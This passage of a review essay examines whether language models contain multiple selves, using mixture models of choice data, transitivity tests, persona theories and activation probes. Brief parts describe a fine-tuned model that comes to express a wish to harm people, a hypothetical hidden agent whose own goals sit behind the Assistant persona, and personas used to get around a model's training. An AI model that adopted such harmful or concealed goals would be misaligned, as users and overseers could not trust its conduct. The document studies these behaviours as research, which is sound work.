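To describe the choices with several rankings, Chawla and colleagues start from the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each item i a score θ(i). The chance of choosing i over j is σ(θ(i) − θ(j)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)). They make two additions. The first is a chance α that the model ignores the scores and picks at random, because language models faced with hard ethical choices often refuse or announce a random pick. The second is a set of components, each with its own scores, its own α and a weight π. The complete formula is

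P(i over j) = Σₖ πₖ · [αₖ/2 + (1 − αₖ) · σ(θₖ(i) − θₖ(j))].

For example, suppose the first component has a weight of 0.7, scores i two points above j and picks at random 20 percent of the time. It chooses i at a rate of 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.88, or about 0.80. Suppose the second component has a weight of 0.3, scores i one point below j and never picks at random. It chooses i at a rate of about 0.27. Together they choose i about 64 percent of the time.

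The researchers don't set the number of components in advance, but they allow at most five. A stick-breaking prior gives the first component a random share of the total weight, the second a random share of what is left, and so on. Fitting the model to the choices then adjusts these weights, and components that contribute nothing end up with almost no weight.

To summarise the weights in one number, the researchers calculate

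effective number = exp(−Σₖ πₖ ln πₖ).

The effective number is 1 when one component has all the weight and 3 when three components have equal weight. The human choices in the moral dilemmas split into components with weights of 59, 26 and 15 percent. The formula gives about 2.58 for these rounded weights, close to the reported 2.57. The table shows all the effective numbers. Asterisks mark fits that did not settle reliably.

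| | Moral dilemmas | Half-lives | Jokes | Cities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 4.89 | 4.08 | 1.64* | 2.99 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 3.86 | 1.99 | 2.00 | 2.18 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.93 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.00 | 1.00 | 3.12 | 1.00 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 2.43 | 1.00 | 3.49* | 4.86 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 2.81* | 4.48 | 1.88 | 3.03 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 2.85 | 2.97* | 1.00 | 1.11 |
| Humans | 2.57 | | | |

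No model has a consistently high or low number of components across tasks. Gemma 4 31B has one component on three tasks and about three on jokes, while OLMo 3 7B has one on half-lives and nearly five on cities. If a model had the same set of selves on every task, we might expect the number to vary less, although two selves could disagree about morals and still give the same ranking of half-lives.

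### Predicting pairs left out of the fit

A model with five components has about 250 adjustable numbers, compared with about 50 for a single ranking, so it will fit the data better even if the extra components are meaningless. Chawla and colleagues therefore divided the pairs of items into five groups, hid all the answers for one group, fitted the models to the rest and used them to predict the hidden answers. This left each item with about 39 of its 49 comparisons, enough to place it in each component's ranking.

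The mixture predicted the hidden answers at least as well as the single-ranking models in most cases. Its advantage was largest on the moral dilemmas and half-lives, and small or absent on jokes and cities. These predictions are better evidence for a mixture than the violations of the strong rule, because a quirk that affects one pair, such as a letter the model favors, does not help predict answers on other pairs.

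Chawla and colleagues attribute the small gains on jokes and cities to the models having close to one component there. Their estimates contradict this, since five of the seven models have an effective number of components of at least 1.6 on jokes and four have more than 2 on cities. The method can therefore find several components on tasks where they add little to prediction.

The comparison also left out the strongest single-ranking models. The mixture was compared only with two versions of Bradley–Terry, one with random picks and one without, and neither can produce violations of the strong rule. The Thurstonian model that Mazeika and colleagues used can, because it gives each item a separate spread. It needs only about 50 more parameters than a plain ranking, whereas a five-component mixture needs about 200 more. If the Thurstonian model predicted the held-out answers as well as the mixture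 did, there would be little reason to prefer several rankings.

### Two human moralities and the population of Denver

The components are easiest to interpret in the human data, where each follows a recognisable principle across many kinds of person. The largest favours sparing children and pregnant women over executives and criminals. The second, with 26 percent of the weight, favours sparing doctors, executives and people who cross legally over children and pregnant women. The human data combine many people's votes, so these components may describe two groups of people, individuals who waver between two principles, or both.

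Gemma 4 31B's single ranking has a correlation of 0.68 with the largest human component. Gemma 3 12B's components are harder to interpret. One spares a pregnant woman but sacrifices a child in a stroller. Chawla and colleagues could not match either component to one of the two human principles, and a component is a weak candidate for a self if no principle explains its ranking.

The factual tasks raise a more general objection. A model's values should not affect its estimate of a city's population, so if each component were a value system, the factual tasks should produce only one. Yet eight of the 14 factual fits had an effective number above 1.5, compared with 11 of the 14 fits on jokes and moral dilemmas. Chawla and colleagues attribute the components to different value systems in the subjective tasks and to "structured confusion" in the factual ones. They base this distinction on the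 subject of the questions, and the effective number cannot show whether a second component is a value system or a repeated mistake.

A mistake can produce a component, as it does with Denver. Denver is the 19th largest American city, but two of DeepSeek-R1 14B's components, with a combined weight of 41 percent, rank it third. The largest component ranks it 41st. Suppose every component ranks one city 10th and another 30th, the remaining components agree with the largest about Denver, and there is no other noise. The model then always picks the city ranked 10th over the one ranked 30th, and picks each of them over Denver 59 percent of the time. The strong rule requires it to pick the city ranked 10th over Denver every time, so the model violates the rule by 0.41.

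One ranking in which Denver's position is uncertain would produce the same three rates. The language model might estimate Denver as huge on some runs and mid-sized on others, while its estimates for the other cities stay the same. A Thurstonian model would represent this by giving Denver a large spread. The language model's scores correlate strongly with the cities' true populations, which suggests that most cities stay in roughly the right order.

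This suggests a way to examine the moral components too. If two of them differ only in where they rank two or three people, uncertainty about those people is a simpler explanation than different values. Different values should change the rank of everyone who shares some feature, as happens with high-status people in the second human component.

### What else could add components

Chawla and colleagues tested their method on simulated choices whose true components they knew. It recovered a single component almost perfectly. With five components, it recovered the order of the scores more reliably than their exact values, and it did worst on the components with the least weight. Recovery also failed when many components had similar scores or when random picks dominated.

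The method allows at most five components, and DeepSeek-R1 14B's 4.89 on the moral dilemmas means that all five have almost equal weight, perhaps in proportions like 27, 23, 19, 17 and 14 percent. A model with 20 rankings would probably get a similar result, as might one whose choices don't come from a mixture at all. The reported uncertainty, from 4.86 to 4.91, assumes that a mixture of at most five components is the correct description, so the narrow range isn't evidence for that assumption.

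All the simulated choices came from a mixture, so the check doesn't show what the method does with other kinds of data. It could find three components in choices that came from one ranking with hard comparisons, because extra components give it a way to break the strong rule. Simulating such a chooser and counting the components would test this. Chawla and colleagues acknowledge the related problem that their method can't distinguish several rankings from noise that moves several items together. For instance, two jokes about marriage might both seem funnier on some runs.

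The strong rule failed even in the nine of 28 fits that had an effective number of components of 1.11 or less. A single Bradley–Terry component never breaks this rule, so something other than extra components, such as hard comparisons, position or letters, must account for the violations in those nine. The median excess shortfall was 0.077 for OLMo 3 7B on half-lives, with one component, and 0.026 for GPT-OSS 20B on the moral dilemmas, with nearly four. On average, though, the shortfall was smaller in the nine fits (0.029) than in 18 fits with more components (0.043).

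### Tests of the weak rule and the bound of 2

A violation of the weak rule, or of the bound of 2 on the sum of the rates around a cycle, is more informative than a violation of the strong rule. Chawla and colleagues do not report the number of either. Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, tested both kinds of condition on other models. They asked each model which of two briefly described acts was morally worse. Each act violated one of seven principles, such as fairness, loyalty or care for people's physical well-being, which gave 21 pairs of principles. Six levels of severity, two orders and five models produced 60 sets of 21 choice rates. They read each rate from the probabilities of the first token, so the rates had no sampling error.

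| Requirement | Sets that met it |
|---|---|
| One ranking that every pair follows at least 50 percent of the time | 36 of 60 |
| One ranking that every pair follows at least 90 percent of the time | 8 of 60 |
| Some fixed mixture of rankings | 13 of 60 |

If each pair were equally likely to go either way, a set would meet the first requirement about 0.24 percent of the time (7!/2²¹). The models' choices were therefore much more orderly than coin tosses. The mixture result is worse for composite agency, because in 47 of the 60 sets, no fixed mixture of any number of rankings could produce the rates. At least 23 sets were consistent with one ranking but with no mixture. This happens, for example, when a model always picks X over Y and Y over Z but splits evenly between X and Z, which makes the sum around the cycle 2.5. However, the rates have no sampling error, so a set fails even if it exceeds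 a limit by a tiny amount, and the counts don't show how large the failures were.

Each set also contains only one order, so position can affect both results. In one of Grok's sets, reversing the order changed the ranking almost completely, moving physical care from first place to sixth and swapping 18 of the 21 pairs. When a pair swaps, the model has picked the same position both times. Yet both orders met the first requirement, so a ranking that meets it can come mostly from a tendency to pick one position. Only four of the 30 combinations of model and severity gave the same result in both orders, and three of those were from GPT-5.2.

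When Wasson and colleagues averaged all 12 sets for each model, four of the five models met the first and third requirements, and all four ranked physical care first and loyalty last. Gemini 2.5 Flash's averaged results fit a mixture although none of its separate sets did, which the researchers call an aggregation artifact. Averaging can hide a violation, because sums of 2.3 in one set and 1.5 in another average to 1.9. But it also cancels position bias, so some of the improvement may be real. Averaging the two orders separately at each level of severity would show how much of it is.

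Chawla and colleagues have the same problem because they fitted their mixture to choices pooled over four prompts and two orders. A mixture can fit the pooled choices even if it fits none of the eight conditions, and one component could come mainly from the prompts that assign a role. They repeated their test of the strong rule within each condition but do not report fitting the mixture to each condition separately. Components that reappeared in each condition would be better candidates for selves.

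### When having no preference looks like a mixture

An earlier study by some of the same researchers seems to favour mixtures. *Benchmarking the Rationality of AI Decision Making Using the Transitivity Axiom* (Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober, 2025) tested ten versions of Meta's Llama 2 and Llama 3 on choices between gambles, such as a 7 in 24 chance of $5.00 and an 8 in 24 chance of $4.75. There were five sets of five gambles and six ways of writing the numbers.

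For each combination, they calculated Bayes factors, which compare how well two theories predict the data. They tested weak stochastic transitivity and a mixture of rankings separately, each against a theory that allows any choice rates. Only 11 of the 600 Bayes factors gave substantial evidence against either form of transitivity: ten against the mixture and one against weak stochastic transitivity. The mixture predicted the data best in most cases.

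A model with no preferences would also get this result. If it picks each gamble in a pair half the time, an equal mixture of any ranking and its reverse reproduces its choices exactly. The weak rule fits such data less well, because tiny deviations from 50 percent can create a cycle. The mixture is also more restrictive: for five gambles, about 5 percent of possible choice rates satisfy it, compared with 12 percent for the weak rule. When the data agree with a theory, its Bayes factor is higher the more restrictive it is, so the mixture can reach up to about 20 and the weak rule about 8.

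Song and colleagues combined the two orders of each pair, so a model that always picked the first gamble would appear to choose each gamble half the time. This could explain why the mixture did best so consistently in the base models, which have not been trained as chat assistants. All 11 failures came from the chat and instruct models, seven of them from Llama 3 8B Instruct. Reporting how far the choice rates were from 50 percent would show whether the base models had any preferences to mix.

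### Different answers to an identical prompt

Fixing the prompt and order did not remove all the violations in the study by Chawla and colleagues, so differences between prompts that each bring out one self can't explain all of them. A composite explanation of the remaining violations needs selves that vary between runs of the same prompt, or between pairs of items.

A reasoning model such as DeepSeek-R1 14B could work this way, because the random choice of early words may commit it to one line of argument. A run that begins by discussing the vulnerability of children could reach a different answer from one that begins by discussing who was crossing legally.

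This is harder to imagine in a model that answers with a label straight away. The label probabilities are the same on every run of the same prompt, and randomness enters only when the program picks a label, so no self can take charge of one run and not another. Qwen 2.5 14B doesn't write out reasoning first, yet it has an effective number of 4.48 on half-lives. Its components describe how the probabilities vary across pairs of isotopes, rather than states the network was in on different runs.

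For reasoning models, an experimenter could test for switching by asking two questions in the same run. Suppose two selves have equal weight and always disagree about both questions. Both answers will always come from the same self if one self controls the whole run, but only half the time if a self is drawn afresh for each answer. Chawla and colleagues asked about each pair separately, so their data can't distinguish these cases. The experimenter would also need to vary which label marks each self's preferred option. Otherwise, a model that repeats its previous label would look like one controlled by a single self.

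## Measurements of preferences and personas inside the network

Chawla and colleagues inferred the rankings from choices alone. Researchers can check whether anything inside a model corresponds to such rankings by examining what the network computes before it answers. They first need an idea of what a self might consist of. The best-developed proposal is that a self is a persona, one of many characters that a model has learned to imitate.

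### How a model could come to contain many characters

During pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next token in a vast collection of text. Much of this text records what people say and do, so a model predicts it better if it can work out what each person knows and wants. Marks and colleagues give the example of a story in which Linda asks David to recommend her for a job he secretly wants. To continue the story plausibly, a model has to represent David's motives as well as Linda's.

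The idea goes back at least to *Simulators*, a 2022 essay on the forum LessWrong in which a writer known as janus described language models as simulators of characters. Shanahan and colleagues took a similar view in *Role play with large language models* (2023). Marks and colleagues credit both and don't claim the idea as their own. They named it the persona selection model and collected evidence that post-training draws the Assistant from these characters instead of building a new kind of speaker.

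Betley and colleagues trained a model to write insecure code and found that it began to express a wish to harm people in unrelated conversations. This makes sense if the training raises the odds that the Assistant is a malicious character. The effect disappears when the training prompts ask for insecure code, since a well-meaning character would then write it too.

*Story Imprinting* (2026) shows that a persona can bring an unrelated trait with it. The researchers fine-tuned Kimi K2.6 on stories in which helpful characters start talking about bees when someone tells them not to do something, while dismissive characters start talking about crows. They also swapped the animals, in case one was easier to learn. In ordinary chats afterwards, the Assistant showed the helpful characters' quirk about half the time and the dismissive characters' quirk about a tenth of the time. When a system prompt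 made the model dismissive, the dismissive characters' quirk became the more common one. If a model switched from one self to another, we would expect unrelated traits to change together in this way, although here the researchers had created the pairing through training.

Preferences spread in a similar way. In other stories, a character's body language suggested an unstated liking or dislike for spreadsheets. The Assistant chose spreadsheet tasks over emotional support 66 percent of the time after training on the stories that suggested a liking, and 16 percent after training on those that suggested a dislike. The stories never mentioned logic puzzles or comforting books and films, but given a choice between them, the Assistant chose the puzzles 61 percent of the time after the first training and 32 percent after the second. The researchers say the influence of purely human characters may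 conflict with the persona selection model, but the conflict isn't obvious, because Marks and colleagues expect the Assistant to borrow from human characters.

*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* put a chosen persona into the pretraining text of small models by adding first-person moral reflections on about a tenth of the documents. Post-training then attached this persona to the Assistant. In moral dilemmas, models trained on the reflections throughout pretraining ranked truthfulness and justice highest, while the others ranked learning and creativity highest. The benefits shrank when the post-training conversations didn't match the persona.

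These results explain where several selves could come from, but they don't show that a deployed model switches between them. If post-training makes the model respond as the Assistant in every chat, users always deal with one self. Marks and colleagues can also explain some contradictions without a change of character. When asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, Claude Haiku 4.5 confirmed in its reasoning that it does, then answered that the equation was incorrect, then corrected itself. They suspect that the model was trying to portray one character who says no to trick questions and is good at arithmetic, but did so badly.

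### One agent behind the characters, or none

Marks and colleagues are unsure how much of a model's behaviour the Assistant accounts for, and they describe several possibilities. At one extreme, the network is an agent with its own goals and plays the Assistant as an actor plays Hamlet. Supporters of this view call the agent a shoggoth, after a fictional monster, and draw the Assistant as a mask it wears. At the other extreme, the network is like an operating system, and any goals belong to the characters it runs.

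A third possibility, the router, is closest to what this discussion has called switching. Post-training might teach the network a simple rule for choosing which character answers. Suppose the network can produce Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. If developers train the model to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics, it could learn to be Alice most of the time and Bob whenever the Olympics come up. The model would then contradict itself even though both characters answered honestly.

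An experiment on Claude Sonnet 4.5 suggests that the Assistant's preferences also affect what the model writes in the user's turn. In the prompt, a user says that a coin flip will decide between a task the model likes and one it dislikes, then begins to report the result, and the model completes the sentence. In one case, where heads meant the preferred task, the model gave "heads" a probability of 88 percent and "tails" 1 percent. The preferred result was also more likely on average across 50 versions, whereas the base model gave each side about 50 percent.

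A shoggoth with the Assistant's tastes would explain this result, but so would an operating system in which the Assistant's traits have leaked into other speakers, as Marks and colleagues point out. Either way, the result is evidence against separate selves that each influence only their own speech. Marks and colleagues also report some evidence against the shoggoth. Given a request for a poem about cats without the usual chat formatting, Claude Opus 4.6 continued it as a fragment of a data file, much as a base model might. A hidden agent with stable goals would have had no obvious reason to do that.

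### A probe for preferences

*Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct search for preferences inside a network. The researchers gave two open-weight models, Gemma 3 27B and Qwen 3.5 122B, pairs of tasks and had them choose which to complete. The 6,000 tasks included real user requests, competition mathematics and requests for help with crimes. The researchers then fitted a utility for each task, as Mazeika and colleagues had done for outcomes.

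As a network reads a prompt, each of its layers computes a long list of numbers for every token. These numbers are called activations, and Gemma has 5,376 of them per token in each layer. The researchers recorded the activations at the end of the user's message and looked for a weighted sum that matched the fitted utilities:

predicted utility = w · x + b.

Here x is the list of activations, w is a list of weights and b is a constant. The expression w · x is the sum of each activation times its weight. For example, if the activations are 1.0 and 0.4, the weights are 2 and −1, and the constant is 0.5, the predicted utility is 2.0 − 0.4 + 0.5 = 2.1. A formula of this kind is a linear probe. Its weights also define a direction, because adding a positive multiple of w to the activations raises the predicted utility.

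The probe's predictions for tasks it had not seen correlated with the utilities at 0.87 in Gemma and 0.94 in Qwen. When the researchers left a whole topic out of the training data and tested the probe on it, the correlations were 0.83 and 0.87. A probe might make such predictions by recognising what a task is about, so the researchers trained a second probe on a text encoder, a separate network that represents the content of a text. The second probe was less accurate in both comparisons.

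Better evidence comes from keeping the task the same and changing what the model prefers. After the instruction "you adore cheese", the probe scored tasks about cheese higher, and across such instructions the change in score correlated at about 0.95 with the change in choices. In another test, the researchers used a ten-sentence biography as the prompt and changed only the sentence about the character's interests. The matching task showed the largest change among 50 tasks in 36 of 40 comparisons on Gemma and 26 of 28 on Qwen.

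### The same probe under an evil persona

Gilg and colleagues then told the models to be Damien Kross, a character who enjoys cruelty and finds constructive work disgusting. They paired 500 harmful requests with harmless ones on the same topics, wrote a compliant answer to each, and read the probe at the end of the answer. The table shows Gemma's average score for the harmful requests minus its average score for the harmless ones.

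| | Assistant | Damien Kross |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on Gemma's activations | −4.52 | +1.15 |
| Probe on the text encoder | −3.23 | −1.01 |

The researchers trained both probes only on the Assistant's choices. Under the Damien persona, the probe on Gemma's activations scored the harmful answers higher, so a direction that represents what the Assistant likes seems to also represent what Damien likes. The probe on the encoder's representations of the same conversations didn't reverse its scores, which suggests that the words themselves don't explain the change.

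The reversal appeared only in Gemma and only at the end of the answer. In Gemma at the end of the user's message, and in Qwen at both points, the gap narrowed but kept its sign. The gap also narrowed under Aura, a persona that claims to have an inner life and isn't cruel, so part of the change may come from adding any persona.

The probe may also partly measure how well a text fits the model's current character, not only how much the model likes a task. In Gemma, true statements scored about 1.9 standard deviations higher than false ones, but when the model was prompted to be a pathological liar, false statements scored about 1.8 standard deviations higher than true ones. False statements suit a liar in the same way that harmful answers suit Damien.

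### Seven personas

The researchers also measured separate utilities in Gemma for the Assistant and six other personas: Damien, Aura, a mathematician, a strategist, a contrarian and a slacker. They trained a probe on each persona and tested it on the other six. The Assistant's utilities had a correlation of −0.146 with Damien's, so a probe that detected only what the Assistant would like should have done about that badly at predicting Damien's utilities. When the Assistant's probe was applied to activations recorded under Damien's prompt, its predictions had a correlation of 0.243 with Damien's utilities. In all 42 combinations, the probe did better than expected from the similarity between the two personas' utilities.

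A correlation of 0.243 is still weak. The probe accounts for about 6 percent of the variation in Damien's utilities, compared with about 75 percent for the Assistant's. Some of the shortfall comes from training the probe on only one character. With the total number of training tasks held at 2,000, drawing them from four personas instead of one raised the average correlation on new personas from 0.49 to 0.71.

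The direction also affected choices. The researchers added a multiple of w to the activations for one task in a pair and subtracted it from those for the other, a technique called steering. At the largest strength, about 6 percent of the typical size of the activations, the six personas chose the boosted task about 95 percent of the time, and about 5 percent of the time when the researchers reversed the sign. Steering could make Damien choose a helpful task, so the direction isn't just a signal to obey the persona prompt. The researchers don't rule out that steering makes a task more prominent rather than more attractive.

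However, choices don't depend on this one direction. When the researchers removed it from Gemma's activations, 98 to 99 percent of choices stayed the same, and removing a random direction changed more choices than that. A second direction, at right angles to the first, tracked the personas' utilities almost as well. In a small test on Qwen, where the probe was more accurate than in Gemma, steering hardly changed the choices.

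The probe did not transfer to a sadist persona that Gilg and colleagues gave Qwen through fine-tuning as well as a prompt. The Assistant's probe had a correlation of −0.10 with the sadist's utilities, and the sadist's probe had a correlation of 0.05 with the Assistant's. Separate machinery for the sadist would explain this, but the successful transfers between the seven personas were on Gemma, so the difference could come from the choice of model. Fine-tuning alone doesn't seem to be the cause, because a probe trained on Llama 3.1 8B transferred to eleven characters that other researchers had fine-tuned into it. A prompted sadist on the original Qwen would be a better comparison.

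### Looking for a common preference

If a single agent stands behind every persona, its own preferences might influence all of them. Gilg and colleagues looked for this in the probes' errors. They applied a probe trained on one persona to another and checked whose utilities its predictions resembled. On average, the predictions had a correlation of 0.67 with the training persona's utilities, 0.43 with the tested persona's and 0.38 with the Assistant's. After they controlled for the first two personas, the predictions most resembled the mathematician's utilities, followed by those of the Assistant, Aura and the strategist, which were close to one another.

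The Assistant is therefore not a hidden default that pulls all the other personas towards it, at least in these measurements. The evidence against a shoggoth, an underlying agent with its own preferences that plays the personas, is weaker. The researchers compared the predictions only with the seven personas, so they would have missed an agent with preferences unlike those of any persona. They would also have missed an agent that always played its characters faithfully, because its own preferences would not show in the measurements.

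The Assistant does seem to have a special role when the model is asked whether it wrote a text. In *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona*, G. (2026) had Llama 3.1 70B write one-sentence news summaries as 22 characters, then asked the model, as each character and as the Assistant, whether it had written them. The Assistant claimed 89 percent of the librarian's summaries and 5 percent of the pirate's. The answers weren't symmetrical, as the pirate claimed 97 percent of the dragon's summaries but the dragon claimed only 30 percent of the pirate's.

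G. compared ways of predicting these answers from how uncertain the model was about each next token. For distinctive characters such as the pirate, the best predictor was usually how much less uncertain the character was than the Assistant on the same text. The Assistant ranked in the top three of 23 possible comparison personas for seven of the eight most distinctive characters, but between 15th and 22nd for characters close to the Assistant.

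This could mean that the model represents a pirate persona partly by its difference from the Assistant, which would make the two less like independent agents. But the evidence is correlational and comes from one model. It also concerns recognising text, so it doesn't contradict the finding that the Assistant has no special influence on other personas' preferences.

### Why shared machinery doesn't settle the question

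Damien and the Assistant may each count as a self in the sense used so far, since each has a ranking that covers thousands of tasks and governs choice under its own prompt. The probe also shows that their preferences aren't entirely separate inside Gemma. This result fits both the view that the model has one evaluator and the view that Damien and the Assistant are two selves.

Suppose a task's value depends only on whether it does harm and how much effort it takes:

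value = c × harm + d × effort.

For example, c might be −3 for the Assistant and +1 for Damien, with d at −0.5 for both. A single evaluator could compute c and d from the persona's description, or the network could contain two evaluators with fixed values, with the prompt determining which one runs. Both designs would produce the same choices. If the two evaluators feed into the same later steps, a probe trained on one would also work on the other, and steering those steps would change both personas' choices.

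Some evidence suggests that later steps are shared. The researchers swapped the order of the two tasks in a prompt, then copied the activations at the end of the user's message from the swapped run into the original run. In a test of 200 prompts, this reversed about 84 percent of choices. It still reversed about 31 percent when they copied the activations into a prompt about two unrelated tasks. Part of what the network stores at that point therefore seems to be a position, such as "the second one", and any number of selves could express their choices through such a signal.

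One sentence about cheese, or one interest at the end of a biography, was enough to change the relevant scores. This is evidence for a single evaluator that takes the persona as an input, because a model is unlikely to contain a separate self for every such sentence. Someone who explains the choices by multiple selves could reply that personas vary continuously and that each prompt selects a slightly different one, but this abandons the claim that a small number of rankings explains the choices.

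Damaging specific parts of the network would better distinguish the two views. If Damien and the Assistant have separate evaluators, researchers should be able to disable Damien's preferences across many topics while leaving the Assistant's intact, whereas damage to a shared evaluator should disturb both. Removing the probe's direction does not provide this test, because it barely changed even the Assistant's choices.

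Researchers could also test this by blending the personas, adding the activity that distinguishes Damien from the Assistant a little at a time. If the model has one evaluator, c should rise gradually from −3 to +1, and tasks that do slight harm for little effort should become acceptable before very harmful ones that take more effort. If the model switches between two fixed selves, each run should follow one complete ranking or the other, with Damien's appearing more often as researchers add more of this activity. The test would not distinguish a single evaluator from two selves whose utilities the model adds together, since a weighted sum also changes gradually.

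### Drift within a conversation

Most of these personas came from explicit instructions. A person told to choose as a villain would also produce a villain's ranking, and nobody would infer a second self from that. The idea of composite agency is more interesting if personas change without instructions.

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) measured such changes in Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They had each model answer 240 questions in 275 roles, such as reviewer, bard and ghost, and averaged the activations for each role. They then subtracted the average of the roles from the average for the default Assistant and called the resulting direction the Assistant Axis. It roughly matches the direction along which the roles differ most from one another. The axis also affects base models, which more often described themselves as therapists or consultants when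 the researchers pushed them towards the Assistant end. This is what one would expect if post-training builds on characters that already exist.

The researchers then had other AI systems play users in conversations of up to 15 turns. All three models stayed near the Assistant end during coding and writing help, but drifted away from it when users discussed emotional problems or pressed them about their own nature. They drifted even though none had instructions to play a character.

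The latest user message explained 53 to 77 percent of the variation in a model's position on the axis, but only about 10 percent of the variation in how far the model had moved since its last reply. Lu and colleagues conclude that the position depends mainly on the latest message and less on the model's previous position. This looks more like a system responding to its input than a second self that takes and keeps control. The evidence is indirect, because a user's latest message also depends on what came earlier.

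A shift along the Assistant axis doesn't by itself show that the model's preferences have changed. The researchers averaged activations over the words of each reply, and comforting someone takes different words from fixing code, so position can shift even when the persona stays the same. The axis also doesn't identify which character has replaced the Assistant. An angel and a demon are about equally far from the Assistant, but the demon gave more harmful answers.

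### Personas during ordinary changes of wording and task

None of these studies measured persona activity while a model faced the same choice in gain and loss wording, or in a news article and a Reddit post. Gilg and colleagues measured preferences but mostly instructed the model to change them. Lu and colleagues measured uninstructed drift but didn't hold a set of options fixed while changing the context. The proposal that loss wording brings out a bold self, or that a vlog script and a school essay bring out different selves, is therefore still supported only by the models' choices.

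In the results on drift, requests for a particular authorial voice were among the messages that moved models away from the Assistant, while requests to edit a text or answer a technical question kept them close to it. The vlog script task in *LLMs Contain Multitudes* calls for such a voice. If persona drift causes the shifts in that study, the vlog script should move the model further from the Assistant along the axis than the school essay does, and the pairs of options whose ranking changes should be those on which the two characters disagree.

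Lu and colleagues also developed a method, activation capping, that could test the cause. It sets a minimum position on the Assistant Axis. If the minimum is 5 and the model's position falls to 2, the program adds 3 and changes nothing else. Capping cut harmful answers by nearly 60 percent on prompts that used personas to get around a model's training, without lowering scores on tests of ability. They used it on Llama 3.3 70B, which was also one of the models in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*.

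Researchers could switch capping on and repeat that study's choices between countries. If most of the differences between writing tasks disappeared, drift away from the Assistant would be a likely cause. If they remained, the cause could be a guess about the reader, a distortion in how the model values the options, or a change between characters that are equally close to the Assistant. Capping might also fail to prevent a change of character in the outbreak problem, since a cautious adviser and a bold one might both be near the Assistant end. To test for that change, researchers would need to have the model play cautious and bold characters on unrelated topics, find the direction that separates them, and check whether loss wording moves the model along it before it chooses.
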